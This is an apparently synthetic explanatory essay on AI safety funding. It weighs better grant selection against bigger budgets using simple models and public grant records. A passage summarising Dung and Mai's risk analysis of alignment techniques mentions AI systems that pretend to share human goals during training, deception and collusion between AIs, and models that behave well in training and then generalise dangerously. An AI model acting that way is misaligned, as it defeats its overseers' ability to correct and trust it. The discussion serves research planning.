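# Research Choice versus Total Spending in AI Safety Funding

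## What it means to compare research choices with spending

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders decide how much to spend on it in total and which research to support. A foundation can work on moving more money or on judging proposals better. The same small staff usually has to do both, so it matters which improves the results more.

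Definitions of AI safety research vary. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey, covers work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects" and leaves out public policy and misuse by people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition with four areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, monitoring and controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Within these areas, researchers pursue agendas, which are lines of work with a shared problem and method. Examples include interpretability, the attempt to read what goes on inside a model, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. A funder's portfolio is all the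 agendas and projects it supports at one time.

Much of the money for work outside the AI companies comes from philanthropists. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles a dozen others, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors. Governments also fund this work. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI companies contribute mostly by employing safety researchers, who make up under 5% of the workforce at each of the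 five large companies that Arb Research looked at.

A grant is money that a funder gives to support a piece of work or an organisation's general operations, without expecting repayment or a share of ownership. AI safety grants range from $100 for an individual to the $160 million that Coefficient approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A grantmaker is the person who investigates a proposal and recommends a grant.

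### Four decisions in one grant

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaking fund that has since closed, published a list of fictional grants that its managers had blended from real applications. One was a one-year, $120,000 stipend for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to develop a new approach to interpretability using language models. A funder that approves this application chooses an agenda (interpretability), a project within that agenda (the new approach), a team (this researcher) and a date (now rather than later).

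People often confuse the choices of agenda, project and team, and "they fund the wrong research" can refer to any of them. A funder can get one right and another wrong, for example by backing a first-rate team for years on an agenda that leads nowhere, or by giving a promising agenda to people who cannot carry it out. The choice of agenda is the broadest. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, compared 34 areas of work to find where the next dollar would most reduce risk, and concluded that policy advocacy was neglected. This is a criticism of the whole portfolio, and any single technical project may still have deserved its money. The difference between judging a project and judging a team is less obvious. The fund's managers described a common borderline case in which an established researcher was excited about a student's project but the managers were not. They could still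 fund it if the student showed exceptional talent.

Some funders deliberately choose the team first. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) argued that a funder looking for rare big successes should find people it trusts and defer to them, because they know far more about the work than the funder does. He also said he knew of no reliable and reasonably quick way to evaluate people, and warned that backing whoever seems most impressive steers money towards fields that are already popular. A funder that chooses by team is therefore still choosing an agenda, and may do so by accident.

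Choosing when to make a grant is partly a decision about research and partly one about spending. A funder that holds back $10 million in the hope of better proposals next year also spends less this year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues against waiting because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years. The Long-Term Future Fund evened out its spending over months but not over years. Its managers left the longer-term timing to their donors because they did not consider themselves experts on when the money would do the most good and could not invest idle funds well.

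### The funding bar and the next grant

Every funder with more applicants than it can fund has a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average score passed a threshold. That threshold was historically between 2.0 and 2.5, but it had risen to 2.9 by August 2023 because the fund was receiving more good applications and less in donations.

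The fictional grants show what gets funded as the bar falls. With only $100,000 to spend over six months, the managers would still have funded a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading safety organisation. With $5 million, they would have added a Spanish translation of a series of blog posts. With $10 million, they would also have funded a $2,000 travel grant for a student to present a paper that they did not think particularly impactful. An extra donation buys the marginal grant, which is the one that a small change in the budget would add or remove, though donors tend to picture the average grant or the best one.

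A project below the bar need not be a bad project. When a grantmaker at the largest funder appealed for new colleagues in Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter named five organisations that could each, in his view, put another $10 million to good use. The grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups, but explained that an organisation might be able to spend more in ways that do some good, only "not above our ROI bar on the current margin". (ROI is return on investment.)

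A grant can also clear the bar and change very little, if somebody else would have paid. Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it for any agent, a funder included, as

counterfactual impact = value of the world − value of the world without the agent.

The second term describes a world that nobody observes, so in practice someone has to estimate it.

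### Two ways to choose wrongly

A funder can pay for work that turns out weak or harmful. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) describes a case from outside AI. Open Philanthropy supported a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States in 2016, but the programme helped 58. American farmers were less interested, and the visa process was harder, than Open Philanthropy had expected. It did not renew the grant.

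The opposite mistake is to reject strong work or never find it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, David Baker's plan to bring machine learning into protein design had trouble attracting sustained money from traditional sources. Coefficient Giving began supporting his laboratory on a large scale in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The funders who had turned down the plan made this second mistake, and we know about it only because someone else paid for the work. A rejected project usually doesn't happen, so nobody can say what it would have been worth. Records of past grants therefore show much more of the first mistake than of the second.

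Selection errors are hard to identify. After the Haitian programme's grant ended, two of the participating farms secured visas for another 59 workers, and the funder conceded that it might have stopped too early. A bad result also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind a grant was bad. Coefficient Giving treats a grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 as equally good. A funder that makes many grants of the second kind should expect about nine in ten to fail. The term "selection error" includes those failures, so no funder can eliminate its errors, and one that tried would have to give up grants with a low chance of success and a large potential benefit.

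### A question that evidence could answer

"Choice matters more than money" is too vague to test. A sharper version asks whether the field would gain more from doubling the budget at today's quality of choice, or from better choice at today's budget. Write V(B, q) for the value of the research that a budget B buys when funders choose with quality q. With q₀ for today's quality and q₁ for some improved quality, the comparison is between

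V(2B, q₀) − V(B, q₀) and V(B, q₁) − V(B, q₀).

Suppose a hypothetical funder pays for ten projects of equal cost that are worth 100 units in total, and the next ten on its list are worth 40 in total. Doubling the budget to fund those as well gains 40. If one of the next ten is worth 30 and the weakest funded project is worth 1, swapping them gains 29 at no extra cost. If instead each of the next ten is worth 4, no swap gains more than 3, and doubling the budget is clearly better.

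Part of the answer depends on how quickly projects become less valuable below the funding bar. The Long-Term Future Fund's later post, *The grant decision boundary*, told donors that extra money would buy projects of "similar or slightly lower quality" compared with those the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. Open Philanthropy made a related point about its own giving, that when many grants are close to the bar, a small shift in the bar changes whether many of them get funded. Both describe small changes in a budget. Doubling the budget would fund projects much further down the list, where the Long-Term Future Fund's own examples look much weaker.

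Doubling a budget is a definite change, but better research choice has no natural unit. It could mean adding a second reviewer, investigating for another month, or having perfect hindsight, which no funder will ever have. A fair test has to specify the improvement and include its cost.

Choosing research mostly takes grantmakers' time, which is also what limits spending. Coefficient Giving says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Founding a new organisation to fill a gap takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications does. In 2026 the funder shortened its investigations and cut the approvals for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator. These changes let it spend faster, but they may also make its choices worse. A new grantmaker could help it either spend faster or choose better.

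### One small funder and the whole field

The value of doubling a budget can depend on whose budget it is. If a fund that gives away $5 million a year doubles its giving, it supports a few more projects that just missed the field's cutoff, and the cutoff hardly moves. The second $5 million may do nearly as much good as the first. If the whole field doubles its spending, all funders move further down the list of projects at once, and they soon compete for the same few experienced teams. More money may bring in more teams, but only after a delay.

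Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If one small funder turns down a strong project, another may back it, but if every funder turns it down, the project is lost unless its researchers can work unpaid. A small funder can also pick excellent projects and achieve little if a larger funder was about to pay for them, so choosing well means finding good projects that other funders would miss.

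Funders' separate impacts can add up to more or less than the impact of the field. Sempere gives the example of two donors who each have $1,000. If both give to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, the project needs both gifts, so each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, and the claims add up to 30. The sum is too low in the case of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero because the world would still have had calculus from the other.

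This affects decisions as well as bookkeeping. In the example with the two donors, each could instead have funded a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, for a total of 20. But if each donor looks only at the difference their own gift makes, both will prefer the shared project, which produces 15 units in total. Sempere proposes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined, so that the shares always add up to the total. Calculating it requires knowing what every combination of funders would have achieved, and nobody knows this for AI safety.

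### Why nobody can simply measure the result

In global health, a funder can state its bar for grants as a number. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* sets the bar for most such programmes at averting the loss of one year of healthy life for around $50. For work on global catastrophic risks, the glossary gives no such price and describes a ranking of grants in five tiers. That work aims to lower the probability of a disaster that may never come, and nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened without it. If no disaster happens, nobody can tell which research deserves the credit, or whether there was any danger. Open Philanthropy tried to separate early signs of progress from demonstrated good by logging a published paper, a new hire or good press coverage as an "update" to its expectations. It reserved the word "impact" for major milestones that it was reasonably confident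 had done good, and few grants produced one.

Funders and reviewers count proxies for safety progress, such as papers and citations. Papers are the easiest to count, but counting them favours problems that researchers already know how to write up. Arb Research concedes that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they take time to accumulate, and a research agenda with many researchers generates more of them than one with few, regardless of how much either improves safety.

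Adoption by AI companies seems closer to the goal, since a method must be used to protect anyone. But companies can leave a sound technique unused for years and adopt a weak one because it also improves the product. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt the best practices.

Organisations that start new projects often measure their results by career transitions and by follow-on funding, the money that a grantee later raises from others. According to Manifund, Halcyon Futures, which funds and incubates such organisations, publishes totals of 30 organisations and companies launched, $500 million in follow-on funding and 200 career transitions. A count of career transitions shows how many people entered the field, but not what they did there or whether they would have come anyway. Follow-on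 funding is partly circular as a measure, because funders watch one another. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research organisation FAR.AI called money from several funders a "strong vote of confidence" in its agenda. It may be one, but if the later funders relied on the earlier ones' judgement, their support is not independent evidence that the agenda is good.

The remaining option is expert opinion, which can account for what the counts miss. But the people who know an agenda well enough to judge it have often spent years working on it, or depend on the funders whose choices they would be judging.

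## What a simple model says about selection and budget size

Two simple models show which quantities determine whether a funder gains more from doubling its budget or from choosing better. In one, a funder picks projects from a pile of applications, and in the other, it divides money among agendas. Nobody has measured the inputs to either model for AI safety, so the numbers below are invented for illustration, and how the results change with different numbers matters more than any single result.

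### Picking projects from a pile

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications for equal amounts and can pay for 100 of them. The projects' values follow a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. Every project is worth something, most are worth less than the average, and a few are worth many times more. The tail is heavier when s, the standard deviation of log value, is larger. At s = 1, a project one standard deviation above the median in log value is worth 2.7 times the median project, and the best 1% of projects hold about 9% of the total value. At s = 2, a project at the same position is worth 7.4 times the median, and the best 1% hold 37%.

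The funder can't see these values, so it gives each application a score. The correlation between score and log value is r, the selection accuracy. The scores are noise at r = 0 and perfect at r = 1. Of two applications chosen at random, the one with the higher score is the better project 60% of the time at r = 0.3 and 70% of the time at r = 0.6.

The funder pays for the top share p of applications by score. Write z for the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average score. For p = 10%, z is 1.28. Then

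share of the pile's total value that the funder gets = Φ(r·s − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. To see why, imagine drawing a unit of value at random instead of a project. Valuable projects come up more often in such a draw, which moves the bell curve of log value up by s standard deviations. Scores follow log value with correlation r, so the curve of scores moves up by r·s. The funder gets whatever part of the moved curve lies above z. With useless scores (r = 0), the formula gives 10% of the value for 10% of the projects, as it should.

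When s = 1, a funder with p = 10% and r = 0.3 gets 16.3% of the value in the pile. Raising r to 0.6 brings this to 24.8%, which is 1.5 times as much. Doubling the budget brings it to 29.4%, or 1.8 times as much, so the larger budget helps more. If the tail is heavier, with s = 2, the same funder starts at 24.8%. Raising r to 0.6 then multiplies the share by 1.9 and doubling the budget multiplies it by 1.6, so better choice helps more.

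The answer also depends on how selective the funder already is. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which each change multiplies the total.

| Share of applications funded | Spread s | Raise r from 0.3 to 0.6 | Double the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

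Better choice beats a doubled budget exactly when the rise in accuracy (r) multiplied by s is larger than the drop in the cut-off that doubling would cause. For a funder that accepts 10% of applicants, that drop is 0.44. At s = 1, r would have to rise by 0.44, from 0.3 to 0.74, to match a doubled budget. At s = 2, a rise of 0.22 is enough. The drop is 0.27 for a funder that accepts 1% and 0.78 for one that accepts 30%. A funder that accepts half of its applicants could double its budget and fund everyone, and its scores would then have no effect on who gets funded.

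Better scores cost money too. If the funder paid for them out of its grants budget, raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 would be worth up to 43% of that budget at s = 1 and 70% at s = 2. Real funders spend far less than that on reviewing. But nobody knows how much another month of investigation would improve accuracy, and it may be very little.

Improving selection and doubling the budget together add more value than the sum of their separate gains. At s = 1, the second hundred grants add 13% of the pile's value when r is 0.3 and 16% when r is 0.6. Doubling the budget therefore adds more value when the funder chooses well, although the increase is smaller relative to that funder's larger starting total.

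Low accuracy also makes extra money look misleadingly good. With r = 0.3 and s = 1, the second hundred grants are worth 80% as much as the first hundred. With r = 0.6, they are worth 63% as much. If the scores were pure noise, the second hundred would be worth just as much as the first. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that more money would buy projects of similar or slightly lower quality. That could be because the field had plenty of good projects left, or because the fund's scores were too weak to separate the good from the mediocre. The first explanation would be much better news, though either is a reason to expect a good return on the next donation compared with the last one.

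### The case for expecting a heavy tail

Large AI safety funders tend to believe that s is high. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016) recounts how Karnofsky committed Open Philanthropy to "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Coefficient Giving still works this way.

Its main argument is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded a new kind of agricultural research that set off the Green Revolution, which is said to have saved about a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for contraceptive research that most of the medical establishment avoided, and it led to the birth control pill. The March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine while other scientists were sceptical. A portfolio with one of these successes could contain many failures and still do very well per dollar.

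Coefficient Giving also argues that philanthropists are well placed to make such bets because they don't have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders. Someone has probably already funded any idea with strong evidence and wide appeal, so the neglected opportunities tend to look strange or uncertain. Coefficient Giving doesn't require its staff to agree on a grant, because compromise among many people filters out unusual ideas.

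The historical cases are good evidence that very large successes happen but poor evidence of how often, because people remember them for having worked and nobody has a list of the equally bold grants from the same decades that failed. Wildeford raised this question in 2016 and offered $1,500 for a study of it. Coefficient Giving names some of its own disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology for suppressing malaria, have advanced the science but haven't yet saved lives. After COVID-19, it also supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness that began well but failed to secure most of the proposed funding.

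### Tails that nobody can foresee

A bigger problem for hits-based giving is that a funder has to predict the hits, at least roughly. In the formula, r and s appear only as a product, which is the spread in log value that the funder's scores pick up. A funder with r = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 24.8% of the value in the pile, and so does a funder with r = 0.3 and s = 2, even though the second funder's pile contains much bigger hits.

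Suppose that much of the difference between projects is luck, such as whether a company happens to need a technique in the year it appears. More luck raises s, because outcomes spread further apart, and lowers r, because scores don't correlate with luck, so the product of the two doesn't change. A funder that sees a heavy tail in its past results can therefore conclude that s is high, but not that better selection would be worthwhile.

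Luck also limits how high r can go. Suppose s = 2 again, but a reviewer with all the information that exists today could foresee only half of that spread. No score could then have a correlation above 0.5 with log value. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the total by 1.57, while doubling the budget multiplies it by 1.63. Even with the heavy tail and reviewers who are as good as possible, better selection no longer raises the total more than doubling the budget does.

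The main unknown here is how much of the tail is foreseeable in AI safety, and the argument from history doesn't help with it. Coefficient Giving itself says that hits are "rare and hard to predict", but it also reports that past performance predicts future results, and calls this one of its most consistent findings. That is a claim about r, but Coefficient Giving gives no figure. Researchers in other fields have measured how well reviewers' scores predict later results, whereas tests within AI safety have mostly measured how often reviewers agree with an expert or with each other.

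A funder can also improve its accuracy by waiting. Coefficient Giving was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement for more house-building, after earlier attempts at zoning reform had repeatedly failed. It gave more when the early activists turned out to be more credible and influential than it had expected. To do this, it needed to notice early progress and have money left, but it didn't need to predict the activists' success. Waiting works less well when early progress is hard to judge, as it is for research meant to prevent a future disaster.

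### Why the chosen projects disappoint

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value, including a careful funder, should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options, the gap grows to 1.54. The more options people compare, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate the value of the option they pick.

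The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Since the estimate for the best option is right on average, the winning estimate must average at least that option's true value. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one, so on average the winning estimate is at or above the chosen option's true value.

When the options differ in true value, the expected disappointment is smaller, because the best option often wins on merit. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

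The effect can be very large when project values are heavy-tailed. If r = 0.3 and s = 2, a grantmaker who takes scores at face value will think an application scoring two standard deviations above the average is worth about 55 times the median project. The score justifies a central estimate of only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, or 3.3 times the median.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating every estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior, meaning the value one would have expected from such a project before analysing it. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. A drug company can base one on thousands of past candidates, but AI safety has few finished projects whose value people agree on.

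If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction shrinks them by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and the same projects get funded. But it lowers the funder's estimate of what its whole budget achieves, which matters to a donor choosing between AI safety and another cause.

The ranking of proposals can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose that true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One proposal extends existing work and has an estimate of 2, with a typical error of 0.5. Another is speculative and has an estimate of 3, with a typical error of 2. The best guess of each proposal's true value is its estimate divided by one plus the square of its typical error. This gives 1.6 for the extension and 0.6 for the speculative idea, so the extension is the better bet despite its lower estimate.

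This complicates hits-based giving, because the boldest proposals usually have the noisiest estimates. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and gives this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a lower-risk grant over a riskier one that looks better on paper. A speculative project can still be worth funding after the correction, but it needs a much larger upside than a funder would naively think.

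### Projects that do harm

A lognormal value is never negative, so the model so far leaves out projects that make things worse. A safety project might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or occupy experienced researchers who would otherwise have done something better. Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best, and cites a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own goal as an example.

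A crude way to include this is to suppose that each project also does a fixed amount of harm, equal to half of the average project's benefit. With s = 1, about 42% of the projects then do more harm than good. Doubling the budget doubles the total harm because it funds twice as many projects, while choosing better adds no harm. For the funder that accepts 10%, better choice now multiplies the net total by 1.75 and doubling the budget multiplies it by 1.71, whereas without the harm, doubling the budget was much better. If the harm equals the whole of the average benefit, so that a project picked at random has no net benefit on average, the multipliers are 2.3 and 1.5.

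The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that harm is fixed. If the most ambitious projects are also the most dangerous, scores that favor ambition will select for harm as well as benefit. Raising r for the benefits alone could then leave the funder worse off.

### When money brings in more applicants

The number of applications isn't fixed either. People train for a field that has jobs, and they apply to funders that have money. If a doubled budget attracts twice as many applications of the same quality, the funder still accepts one in ten and the total exactly doubles. At s = 2, that beats the gain of 1.9 from better choice, so doubling the budget is again the better option.

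The new applications might also be worse. In the extreme case, they are worthless but receive the same range of scores as the old ones. Half of the larger budget then goes to worthless projects, so doubling the budget achieves nothing. Between these extremes, the value of extra money depends heavily on whether the funder can recognise weak new applications.

More applications add little value without more money or better scores. With s = 1 and r = 0.3, a funder that receives ten times as many applications but still funds only 100 gets 1.3 times the value. It would gain more by raising r to 0.6 with the original number of applications.

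Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a stronger version of this in a similar model of drug discovery. In their model, a company tests many candidate drugs and takes forward those with the best test results. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between test results and success in patients by 0.1 did more to increase the share of selected drugs that would succeed than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even testing thousands of times as many barely increased that share.

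Scannell and Bosley offered this as a possible explanation for why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became vastly faster at screening compounds. They suspect that drug companies found effective treatments for the diseases that had good laboratory tests, then moved on to diseases with poor ones. The simulation shows only that this could have happened.

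Their result also depends on success being rare. They looked at cases where one candidate in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand, would succeed, and they note that the figures would differ if most candidates were good. AI safety resembles drug discovery if only a handful of ideas will matter. If a lot of ordinary, competent work is useful, choosing projects accurately matters less and the amount of work funded matters more.

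### Dividing money among agendas

A funder must accept or reject an application, but it can give every agenda some money. How much each agenda should get depends on how quickly returns fall as it grows.

People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason for this. It considers a field with many separate problems, ranging evenly from very easy to very hard, in which a problem's difficulty is unrelated to how useful its solution would be. Researchers solve the easy ones first. The problems that cost about $1 million each are together as useful as those that cost about $100,000 each, but solving them all takes ten times the money. Each tenfold increase in total spending therefore adds roughly the same benefit as the one before.

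Cotton-Barratt found that the pattern doesn't depend much on how well people choose their problems. It appears if they always take the problem with the most benefit per unit of effort, and it roughly appears if they work on everything at once. In one spreadsheet example, there were 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers divided their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. A logarithmic rule predicts that the return on extra effort halves between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the example it fell by a factor of 1.4, and with 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites data on drug approvals, industrial costs and historical research progress that fit the rule.

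There are two reasons to doubt that the rule fits AI safety closely. First, Cotton-Barratt assumes that benefits aren't too heavy-tailed, because one discovery far larger than the rest would put a jump in the curve, and he warns that the rule can break down near the beginning of a field. AI safety is a young field whose largest funders expect heavy tails. Second, returns could fall faster than the rule allows. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can tell which are best, they will do those first, and all later work may add only a limited amount.

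With that caution, suppose that agenda i receives an amount xᵢ and that the total value is

V = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …,

where the weights w measure how much each agenda matters and add up to 1. One more dollar for agenda i adds wᵢ/xᵢ. The best division makes this equal for every agenda, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar. It follows that each agenda's share of the budget should equal its weight. An agenda with a weight of 0.8 should get 80% of the money.

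If the actual shares are aᵢ, the loss is

KL = w₁ ln(w₁/a₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/a₂) + …

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions lies from another. A badly divided budget B achieves exactly as much as a perfectly divided budget of B × exp(−KL), so we can express a mistake about agendas as a sum of money.

The table does this for two agendas with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

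| Share given to the agenda that deserves 80% | Part of the budget wasted | Budget needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 1.2 times |
| 24% | 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 56% | 2.3 times |
| 1% | 96% | 24 times |

If one of two agendas deserves four-fifths of the money, a funder that splits its budget evenly wastes less than a fifth of it. The funder would have to give that agenda less than about a quarter of the money to lose as much as it would gain by doubling its budget. Moderate errors also waste little when there are more agendas. If ten agendas each deserve 10% and the funder gives 15% to five of them and 5% to the others, it wastes 13%. For errors of this size, doubling the budget clearly helps more than correcting the split.

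When an important agenda receives 1% of the money, however, fixing the split is worth far more than any budget increase a funder could realistically hope for. If the agenda receives nothing, the formula gives an infinite loss, because it uses a logarithm even for very small sums. That result is absurd, since the first dollar doesn't have infinite value and someone usually works on a neglected agenda unpaid.

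A small change to the model removes the absurdity. Suppose the value of each agenda grows with ln(1 + x), where x is its funding in units of some modest starting sum, and the whole budget is 100 units. Leaving out an important agenda is still dangerous. A funder that gives nothing to the agenda with a weight of 0.8 achieves only what it could have achieved with about 2 units, well spent. Giving nothing to the minor agenda, with a weight of 0.2, wastes 36% of the budget, twice as much as an even split does.

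In practice, the funder doesn't know the weights. In this model, it should then use the average value it expects for each one. Suppose it thinks agendas A and B are equally likely to be the one that deserves 80% of the budget. An even split is best, and it wastes 18% of the budget whichever agenda deserves more. Giving A 80% would waste nothing if that is the right choice and 56% if B deserves the 80%. Learning the true weights would be worth as much to this funder as a 21% larger budget. That is useful, but a funder with balanced doubts and a spread-out portfolio would gain much less from resolving those doubts than from doubling its budget. A funder that is confidently wrong has much more to gain from learning the true weights, but it is less likely to look for them.

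### Agendas that fail together

Because the agenda model uses a sum, progress on one agenda is equally useful in it whatever happens to the others. That is wrong if the agendas are meant to back each other up. Engineers often protect a dangerous system with several layers of defence, so that an accident happens only when all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this idea to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended.

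In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the techniques always fail in the same circumstances. In the second case, nine of the ten add no protection.

The truth probably lies in between, and even a modest overlap can remove most of the protection. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one shared cause that disables every technique at once. All the techniques then fail together about 5% of the time, and paying for seven more of the same kind, to go from three to ten, lowers that risk by only a small fraction of a percentage point. Adding one technique that also fails 10% of the time but is immune to the shared cause would cut the risk to about 0.5%.

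A less reliable technique can even be worth more than a more reliable one. Suppose the existing method fails 20% of the time. One candidate for a second layer fails only 10% of the time, but always when the existing method also fails, so both still fail together 10% of the time. Another candidate fails 40% of the time, but independently of the existing method, so both fail together only 8% of the time. Dung and Mai argue more generally that research should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the leading methods.

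To see how much the weaknesses of real techniques overlap, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make one fail, such as AI systems that pretend to share human goals during training, or sudden jumps in capability. Three methods were vulnerable to nearly all the same conditions: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three fit easily into the way companies already build their models, which makes them cheap but gives them the same weaknesses.

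Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This may expose a model that is pretending, but it depends on humans being able to judge an AI's work. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It doesn't depend on human judgement in that way, but it can't guarantee that a pretending model will be exposed. Dung and Mai recommend research on whether the two can work together. Both can still fail under one of the seven conditions, in which a model behaves well in training and then generalises in a dangerous way. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, avoided this problem, and Dung and Mai expect such systems to perform so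 much worse that companies would be reluctant to build them.

These judgements rest on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Some of the details are unreliable. In their summary table, they list iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from, as having no weakness to deception or to collusion between AIs, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. This matters because they recommend the method partly for having so few weaknesses.

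Even if those details were different, scoring each application separately and funding from the top can be a poor way to choose grants. That method makes sense if each project's value is independent of the others. But if techniques share weaknesses, a project's value depends on what the rest of the field has already funded, and the top hundred applications could all be variations on one approach.

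## What public grant records show

Funders publish records of their AI safety grants, and others compile them. These records show roughly how much philanthropic money there is, but much less clearly how it is divided among research agendas.

### How people compile the records

Coefficient Giving lists its grants online by fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table after each round. An entry usually gives the recipient, the amount and a short description of the purpose. These lists have gaps. Manifund found 700 grants worth $30.6 million in the Long-Term Future Fund's public database, but the fund's payout chart adds up to 823 grants and $35.5 million.

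In August 2026, Manifund launched Trace, a database that combines public grant records. At launch it listed over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, totaling $2.8 billion, according to *Announcing Trace*. Software collects most of the data from about two dozen sources, including funders' websites and American charities' tax filings. AI does most of the sorting by cause, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters its best guess. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion, but the increase doesn't measure what funders gave in those months, because finding old grants can also raise the total.

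Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* covers far fewer funders but explains where each figure comes from. The sources include grant databases, job adverts and private messages.

These records often disagree, usually because they count different things. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, the Bulletin gives $409 million, which Manifund got by adding up two of the funder's public lists, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations for the field), which is more than its public list shows for AI as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical AI safety alone. The lists also change over time. In two weeks of September 2026, the 2025 total for the global catastrophic risks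 list fell by $12 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The figures are less reliable for funders that publish little. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent gaps, says it has raised more than $30 million. Trace puts its giving at $47 million, but individual grants make up only 9% of that total, and the rest is a lump estimate.

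### How the funding level has grown

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that the whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, records $43 million in technical safety grants that year from Open Philanthropy alone. A single grant for general support of OpenAI made up $30 million of this, so the 2017 total depends heavily on whether that grant counts as safety research.

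The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that AI safety spending was about $40 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research reached $82 million in 2021, but this included money for later years, such as a five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre. By 2024 its technical grants had fallen to $46 million.

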